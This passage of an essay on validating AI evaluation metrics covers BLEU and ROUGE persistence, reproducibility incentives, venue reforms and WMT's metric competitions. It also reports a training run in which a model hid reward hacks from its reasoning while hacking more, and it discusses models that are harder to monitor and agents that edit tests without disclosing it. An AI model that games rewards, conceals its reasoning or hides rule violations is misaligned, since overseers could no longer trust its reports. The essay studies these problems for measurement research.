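The cost of validating a metric may matter as much as the credit researchers get for doing it. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a careful human check of factual accuracy that took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 per 300-word text. At that rate, checking 100 texts from each of five systems would cost about $15,000, which is a lot to spend on testing someone else's metric.

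### Do citations favour unreliable work?

A more cynical argument is that the research system favours unreliable work. In 2021 Serra-Garcia and Gneezy reported that psychology, economics and social science papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated. Raff (2022) reanalysed their data in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* and disagreed.

The original analysis used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, but the papers had a mean of 438 citations and a variance of 504,639. Raff also found 139 entries in data that supposedly covered 80 papers, and couldn't work out which ones to exclude. Six versions of the analysis used different statistical models, citation sources and fields. Some showed no clear relationship between replication and citations, and in the rest, papers that replicated had more citations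 than papers that failed to.

Raff blamed this inconsistency on pooling fields with very different citation habits, and built a model that estimates the relationship between reproducibility and citations separately for each field and follows citations year by year. Raff found no relationship in psychology, economics or social science, and a positive one in medicine. In a separate set of machine learning papers from an earlier reproduction effort, reproducible papers and papers with public code gathered citations faster.

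This is decent evidence against the cynical version, at least in machine learning. But Raff had picked many of the machine learning papers out of personal interest, and a popular paper may be easier to reproduce because so many people have explained it.

The finding is also compatible with researchers getting little credit for checking others' work, because Raff measured citations to reproducible papers, not credit for reproducing them. The results don't show that citations reward validity either, which is different from reproducibility.

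### Familiar scores

Direct evidence about reviewers comes from a very small study, *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), which interviewed eight computer scientists about public rankings of language models. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected comparisons with the best current models. Those who worked on human-computer interaction, or on systems and privacy, reported no such pressure. The reviewers were asking for comparisons with well-known models, not for specific metrics, but comparing a new result with published ones usually requires the same metric.

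Gehrmann and colleagues found that every paper they analysed that introduced a summarisation model in 2021 used ROUGE, a familiar word-overlap score, and 69 per cent of these papers used no other metric.

Researchers seem to choose even a metric's settings out of habit. ROUGE has many versions, and papers most often report the three based on single words, word pairs and the longest shared sequence. A 2015 paper popularised these three by picking them from the versions used in an earlier competition, without testing the choice. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, later studies found that versions based on three-word or four-word sequences agreed better with human ratings. Switching to those would take almost no effort, so effort can't explain why researchers haven't done it.

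Reiter (2020), in *Why do we still use 18-year old BLEU?*, suspected that researchers treat a metric like the scoring rule of a game. The first plausible rule becomes standard, and players who have learned to win under it resist any change. Reiter doubted that researchers keep BLEU because they know so much about it, although an earlier review by Reiter had collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. Many researchers used BLEU for tasks where the evidence was against it, and ROUGE dominated summarisation with much weaker evidence behind it.

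Reiter's argument is an opinion in a blog post. COMET, a translation metric that appeared the same year, has since gained many users, although BLEU still has more. That is evidence against Reiter's most pessimistic suggestion. Reiter was beginning to wonder whether it was almost impossible to get researchers to use a new metric for an established task.

Reiter, like Gehrmann and colleagues, also describes a circular problem in which researchers avoid a new metric because little evidence supports it, and the evidence stays thin because they avoid it. Developing a good metric takes outputs from many systems and many human ratings, which are hard to get. Translation is a partial exception because of its annual competitions.

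### A good reason to keep an old score

Some of this persistence is sensible. Suppose a team builds a summariser in 2026 and reports only a new metric. Readers can't tell whether the summariser beats a system from 2023 unless somebody scores the older system again, and the older system's code may no longer work. Every team might prefer the new metric if all the others switched, but a team that switches alone loses the comparison. An old metric can therefore stay in use even if nobody thinks it is the best.

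As with calibration error, this doesn't justify reporting only the old score. If teams report both, the new metric will have its own history after a few years. ROUGE has the same weakness as BLEU when researchers compare scores across papers. Gehrmann and colleagues mention anecdotally that ROUGE scores can differ by more than 0.5 points depending on the program used to compute them.

### What journals and conferences have changed

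The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) rewards checking directly, with a Reproducibility Certification for papers whose main purpose is to reproduce other work. Bentham and colleagues received one. Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, count 8 of these certificates in 2023 and 22 in 2024. The journal published about 550 papers in 2023 and 908 in 2024, so the share with the certificate rose from about 1.5 to 2.4 per cent.

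It is hard to say whether the certificate caused this rise. In 2023, the reproducibility challenge moved its papers from the journal ReScience to TMLR, so some of the new certificates may have gone to studies that people would have done anyway. TMLR doesn't seem to have published counts for 2025 or 2026.

TMLR accepts papers of modest significance, but its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* require significant added value beyond simple verification, such as extra analysis, for a certificate. The journal also rejects papers that merely re-implement an idea someone has already reproduced. This is a reasonable way to ration reviewers' time, but one successful reproduction can be luck, and a second team that simply confirmed it would struggle to publish.

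NeurIPS made three relevant changes in 2026:

- The benchmark track became the Evaluations & Datasets track. NeurIPS now explicitly invites critiques, audits and reproductions of existing evaluations, and submissions need not beat earlier results.
- The main track gained a "Negative Results" category, for which NeurIPS (2026) sets a high bar for significance and originality.
- The reproducibility challenge became an official track, which the organisers describe as an experiment in NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*.

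The new reproducibility track will do little to encourage tests of most of the metrics discussed here. It takes only papers that TMLR has already accepted and certified, so simple verification doesn't qualify, and the papers don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The papers must also concern work published since 2025, which excludes the attention studies, the deletion scores and the early tests of written reasoning. There is no such cut-off in the call for the Evaluations & Datasets track, so that track is a better place to submit a test of an old metric.

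That track also requires a new benchmark suite to come with documented code that runs, and NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if it doesn't meet this requirement. This should help with the faults that Chu and colleagues found, at least until the software that the code depends on changes.

Schaeffer and colleagues want a separate track for refutations and critiques, in which the criticised paper's authors could take part in the review. They prefer this name to "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and technically correct but interpreted in a misleading way. The score that Lanham and colleagues used to compare models of different sizes is a good example. The proposal was published as a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, and a panel at the conference discussed it. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have created a track with that name, although its 2026 changes partly overlap with the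 proposal.

Even with those changes, the largest conferences generally can't attach a correction to a published paper, which is another problem that Schaeffer and colleagues raise. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. TMLR's editors, by contrast, can retract a paper for an honest error and attach a notice to it.

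Nobody has yet measured the effect of the 2026 changes. NeurIPS runs from 6 to 13 December and doesn't seem to have published a count of accepted reproducibility papers. Even a high count would need comparing with those from earlier years, because authors may just have moved their work from other venues.

Cheaper checking may matter more than new tracks. Hugging Face's reproduction challenge, described in *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who joined and applied, and listed verified claims on a public leaderboard. The challenge examined more than 2,000 papers for at most $15,000 in credit, although participants had to bring their own coding agents. The human accuracy check described earlier would cost about the same for five systems. But cheap reruns don't supply the known answers or human ratings that validation needs.

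### What companies choose to report

Companies that build models don't depend on academic credit, and they want customers, investors and regulators to think well of their products. Little public evidence shows how they choose which trustworthiness scores to report.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to vote on their answers. According to Sadeghi and colleagues, Meta tested numerous private versions there before releasing Llama 4. It then submitted an experimental version, tuned for chat, that differed substantially from the public release. This case is only a comparison, because the ranking measures popularity rather than trustworthiness.

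Testing many versions and publishing the best score exaggerates quality even if nobody tunes anything. If ten versions are equally good and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

Choosing among metrics has a similar effect. Suppose a company tests a model on five unrelated bias benchmarks, and its rank on each is a matter of chance. It has a 20 per cent chance of finishing in the top fifth on any one of them, but the chance of doing so on at least one is

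1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Desai and colleagues found that bias benchmarks often agree very little with each other, so a company could probably find one that makes its model look good without cheating on any of them. Reporting the same set of benchmarks for every model makes this harder, which is another argument for keeping some old metrics.

Buyers may discount flattering results. Seven of the eight researchers in Sadeghi and colleagues' study knew that companies could game fixed benchmarks. According to the study, all eight still used rankings as a rough guide, although five had known little or nothing about them beforehand.

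Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic, for example, reported weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor. But outsiders can't count how many such results companies keep private.

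## Building measurements that last

People have used BLEU for more than twenty years, which makes it long-lived. A measurement is durable if its scores keep their meaning as models change and people use them in new ways.

Temperature is a durable measurement because its meaning has survived changes in instruments. Electronic sensors have largely replaced mercury, but 20 degrees still means the same thing. Yu and colleagues point out that temperature readings are comparable because physical reference points, such as the freezing point of water, anchor the scale. A trustworthiness metric may also need new questions, judges and code from time to time for its scores to keep their meaning. The hint test's procedure stayed the same, but once the newest models stopped reliably following hints, its score described only a handful of unusual cases.

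### What a metric needs at the start

Nobody can tell whether a metric still measures the intended property unless its developers wrote down what that property was. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the property precisely and listing what the measurement leaves out. For a disputed term, they suggest stating what it doesn't cover, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. Some limits are easy to miss. The problems in AIME, an American mathematics exam, use convenient numbers because students can't bring calculators, so a model's score on them is little evidence of how it handles larger numbers.

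Authors also need to test their metrics on cases with known answers. Such tests showed that most of the established faithfulness metrics did little better than chance. If a metric alters the model or its input, authors need control tasks too, such as the one in which irrelevant text raised the unlearning score.

Metric developers should also check what else their scores track. The relabelling test is one way to do this. Another is Kearns's method of including each language model's size as a separate factor when estimating abilities from benchmark scores. This removed a dominant "ability" that had mostly reflected size, and the new estimates predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method did. Developers could treat explanation length the same way in a faithfulness metric.

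A single judge isn't enough, since the same hint-test answers received three different scores. The judges should also come from different model families. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers and found repeated warnings that metrics can favour text resembling the output of the model they are built on. Authors should report both the average and the range of results across judges.

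Checks against human judgement need enough cases to be informative. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, and its LLM judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77 per cent of 30 responses. With so few responses, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 88 per cent.

How well people agree with one another also matters. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested translation metrics on chemical texts, a subject new to the metrics. Agreement between metrics and people was 0.78 to 0.83, while agreement between people was 0.96. If people had agreed with one another at only 0.83, the best metrics would have looked as good as a human rater.

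A metric can agree well with human judgements overall and still be unfair to one model. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2025), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, argue that treating all systems consistently is as important as correlating with human judgements. Suppose a faithfulness metric overrates one company's models by ten points. Its correlation with the truth across twenty models might barely drop, but every comparison between that company and its competitors would be biased. Developers can check for this by testing the metric on model families they didn't use to develop it.

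### Versions and retirement

Other people can find mistakes more easily if authors publish the score for every item. Outsiders found the error in FaithCoT-Bench's documentation because they could compare each chain's code with its stored answer, which they couldn't have done with only an average.

Yu and colleagues recommend recording everything that could affect a result, including the date the model was accessed, the random seeds, and the exact wording of the judge's prompt and scoring rules. They also want authors to keep revising benchmarks as circumstances change. These recommendations conflict, since every revision makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

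Authors who revise a metric can help readers compare old and new results by numbering the versions and running both on the same models. For example, three models might score 62, 70 and 75 on version 1, and 51, 60 and 64 on version 2. Each model scores 10 or 11 points lower on version 2, so readers can roughly compare a model tested only on that version with the older results. If the models ranked in a different order on version 2, the authors should treat it as a new measurement.

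Neither Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations nor Yu and colleagues' ten include a rule for retiring a benchmark. Authors could write one when they publish, before they have a reputation to protect. Sensible reasons for retirement would include too few scorable cases, failure on new cases with known answers, and evidence that developers have trained models on the metric. Authors can leave a retired metric's data online, with a notice giving the last valid version and the reason for retirement, much as Anthropic explained why it had dropped the hint test.

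### The translation field's yearly test of metrics

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, does much of this work for translation researchers. It runs one competition between translation systems and another between the metrics that score them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the metrics competition worked in 2025.

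The human judgements came from the translation competition, so the organisers of the metrics competition did not have to collect their own. They used translations from around 20 systems for each of 16 language pairs. For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and rated it from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"), and each translation was judged twice. For the other two pairs, the score was calculated from the errors, generally by taking off one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

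The organisers also checked the annotators by having them all rate the same fixed set of translations. Because each translation had a second judgement, the organisers could also enter one annotator's ratings as if they were a metric and see how well a person would have done. To save effort, annotators rated only the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently.

The competition scored 48 automatic raters, including BLEU and other older metrics as baselines, and ranked them in two ways. The first, soft pairwise accuracy, tests whether a metric can tell which translation system is better:

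Soft pairwise accuracy = average over pairs of systems of (1 − |h − m|)

Here h is the human ratings' level of support, from 0 to 1, for the conclusion that the first system is better, and m is the metric's level of support for the same conclusion. If h is 0.95 and m is 0.60, the pair contributes 0.65. A simpler measure would give full credit because the ratings and the metric both favor the first system. The second ranking compares translations of the same text and counts how often the metric puts them in the same order as the annotators, including ties.

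In 2025, raters based on large language models were the best at comparing whole systems, but three older metrics, including chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, were the best on individual texts. The older metrics beat metrics trained on human ratings, even though the trained metrics had done well in recent years. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs more analysis. The test was harder that year, with longer texts and many new language pairs. One of the trained metrics, a 2022 version of COMET, was trained mostly on ratings collected between 2017 and 2019. That metric may have been out of date, but this would not explain why every trained metric fell behind.

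A fixed test would probably have missed this change. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the report on the 2025 translation competition, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The organisers used a program to pick source texts likely to be difficult. Outside teams also contributed "challenge sets" designed to expose weaknesses, and these showed that some metrics still gave high scores to fluent text with the wrong meaning.

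The competition ranks metrics but has no power over which ones researchers report, so it did not displace BLEU. Its rankings also change, so a team that adopted each year's winner would repeatedly lose the ability to compare new results with its earlier ones. The competition did help produce a successor, COMET, which learned from human ratings that WMT had collected. WMT's main contribution has been a steady supply of evidence and training data. According to WMT (2026), the October conference in Budapest again included an automated evaluation task.

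### What a faithfulness competition would use as truth

Schmidtová and colleagues want similar shared annotation tasks for factual faithfulness. WMT's approach would transfer fairly easily because annotators can compare a summary with its source.

Annotators can't tell whether a model's explanation is faithful, so the organisers would have to construct cases where the truth is known. They could edit facts in a model, add hints that change its answers, or set tasks in which the answer reveals how the model reached it. Each method has known weaknesses, and a metric tuned to one may fail on the others. The competition should therefore rank metrics separately on each kind of case and publish all the rankings.

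The organisers would also need new cases and new models every year, and would need to withhold the answers until all scores had been submitted. Otherwise, developers could tune their metrics to the previous year's edits. Some methods need access to a model's parameters, so the competition would depend heavily on open models unless companies agreed to run the tests themselves.

A metric that works on constructed cases might still fail on ordinary explanations. To check this, the organisers could borrow Mayne and colleagues' approach and test whether higher-scoring explanations help observers predict the model's behaviour. Predictive value is only part of faithfulness, but this test wouldn't depend on anything they had planted. A metric that did well on both the constructed cases and this test would have better support than any current faithfulness metric.

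### When training targets the metric

A metric can also stop working because of how developers train the model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google looked for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

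During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The table shows what these figures imply if the model began with 100 hacks and the number of hacks grew by 26 per cent, as the features associated with them did.

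| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |

On this assumption, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about 10 per cent. A metric that counted hacking terms would have shown a 61 per cent improvement while the model was hacking more.

Pressure on the reasoning could have reduced the terms by making the model either hack less or write about hacking less. Before training, 88.8 per cent of hacks left some trace in the reasoning, so reading it was a good way to find them. By the end of training, even a perfect reader could have caught only 63.6 per cent of hacks this way, although nobody had changed the reader. A metric's validity therefore depends on the model and its training, so a validation study done before training may not apply afterwards.

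Google also did a comparison run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. This is one small experiment, so the size of the effect may be quite different in other models.

Choosing between models by a metric exerts weaker pressure than training on it, but can have a similar effect. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best faithfulness score, the choice favours versions that happen to exploit the metric's flaws. Bean and colleagues warn that this can happen across a whole field, as researchers settle on techniques that suit a popular benchmark.

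Google could detect the problem because it had a second source of evidence, the solutions themselves. Developers should keep at least one such measurement out of both training and model selection, and revalidate their main metric after each major training run. Researchers are also starting to measure training pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for working out which pressures make a trait more common during training. It might eventually help developers tell whether training is reducing bad behaviour or only how often the model mentions it.

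### A validation plan for an invented metric

Suppose a company wants a metric that flags undisclosed rule violations by AI agents. The company defines these as runs in which the agent breaks an explicit rule, such as "do not edit the tests", and doesn't tell the user. The definition excludes harmful actions that no rule forbids and doesn't cover whether the agent meant to hide anything. The metric scores the violation and the disclosure separately, so users can see which part went wrong.

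The truth is easier to establish here than for explanations, because a log of file changes shows whether the agent edited the tests. The researchers plant violations in some runs and check that the metric detects them. As controls, they include runs that the metric shouldn't flag, in which the agent either breaks a rule and admits it or edits the tests with permission.

Suppose the metric flags 90 per cent of undisclosed violations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 per cent of the other runs (its specificity). In ordinary use, 2 per cent of runs contain an undisclosed violation. The share of flags that are correct is then

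(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 = 0.27

In 10,000 runs, the metric would flag 180 of the 200 violations and 490 of the 9,800 runs without violations. Only 27 per cent of its 670 flags would be correct, and that share depends heavily on how common violations are.

| Runs with a violation | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 0.2% | 3% |

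If the authors tested the metric on a set in which half the runs contained violations, they could truthfully report that 95 per cent of its flags were correct. A customer who expected the same in ordinary use, where violations are rarer, would be badly misled. The authors should therefore report sensitivity and specificity, and calculate the share of flags that would be correct at a realistic rate of violations.

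The metric would still be useful for deciding which runs people should read. At ten minutes a run, reading the 670 flagged runs would take about 112 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000. Punishing a team or ranking a model based on unchecked flags would be much harder to justify.

Checking the flags also gives a better estimate of how common violations are. The raw flag rate of 6.7 per cent is more than three times the true rate. If reviewers confirm 180 violations, the authors can divide that by the sensitivity of 90 per cent to estimate that there were 200, or 2 per cent of runs. They would need about 140 planted violations to estimate the sensitivity to within five percentage points.

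Planted violations may be easier to spot than natural ones, so reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged runs. Even if they read 300 and found no violations, up to about 1 per cent of the 9,330 unflagged runs, or 93, could still contain one. The true sensitivity could then be as low as 180 / 273, or 66 per cent, so reviewers would need to read more than 300 runs to rule out a large gap between planted and natural cases.

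Researchers then compare judges. Suppose two LLM judges from different companies each flag 67 of the same 1,000 runs, with 40 runs flagged by both. They agree on 94.6 per cent of runs, but judges who flagged runs at random at that rate would agree on 87.5 per cent, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.57. Of the 94 runs that at least one judge flagged, both flagged just 43 per cent. Researchers should publish this overlap and each judge's estimate of the violation rate.

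Next, they test the metric on a model family that they didn't use to develop it. Suppose its specificity is still 95 per cent but its sensitivity falls to 60 per cent, perhaps because the new agents describe their work differently. If 3 per cent of the new agents' runs contain violations, the metric will flag

0.60 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0665

or about 6.7 per cent of runs, the same as for the old agents. The new agents would have 50 per cent more violations and an identical score. This is the kind of inconsistency that Von Däniken and colleagues warn about, and a study of the original models could not have revealed it.

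Finally, the authors write a rule for retiring the metric. They might commit to no longer using it to compare models if its sensitivity on new planted cases falls below 80 per cent for any current model family. They might also suspend it whenever a developer uses its flags in training, until they have retested it on the trained model. The 80 per cent threshold is a judgement, but setting it in advance stops the authors from lowering it after a bad result.

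### Cost and delay

Checking the 670 flags and 300 unflagged runs would take about 160 hours at ten minutes each. The authors would also have to build the planted cases and repeat much of the work for every new model family. A large company could easily do this, but a small academic group might not be able to. Yu and colleagues warn that demanding recommendations could widen inequalities between researchers. Shared test cases, like the human ratings that WMT releases, would reduce the work for everyone.

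A more serious objection is that strict validation delays measurements that people need now. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, an ability that may make a model harder to monitor. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet, and an imperfect test would have been better than none.

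How much validation a measurement needs depends on what people conclude from it. If an unvalidated metric flags an agent for editing the tests, someone can confirm it in the log, and the finding holds even if the metric is poor. If the metric flags nothing, that is very weak evidence of good behavior until someone has measured how often the metric catches real cases. Developers can therefore use a new metric to look for problems almost immediately, but should wait for validation before using it to claim that a model is safe.

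Authors can meet some of the requirements within days, such as defining the property, recording versions and publishing item-level scores, whereas testing new model families may take months. Bean and colleagues accept that not every benchmark will meet every item on their checklist, and ask authors to explain any they skip. Authors could release an urgently needed metric labelled "provisional", with those gaps listed.

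A provisional metric risks becoming permanent once people have old results to compare with. It would help if its developers set an expiry date, stating that nobody should use the metric for new claims after twelve months unless someone has published the missing tests. People who wanted to keep the metric would then have to produce the evidence, whereas critics of BLEU and expected calibration error have spent years arguing against established metrics.
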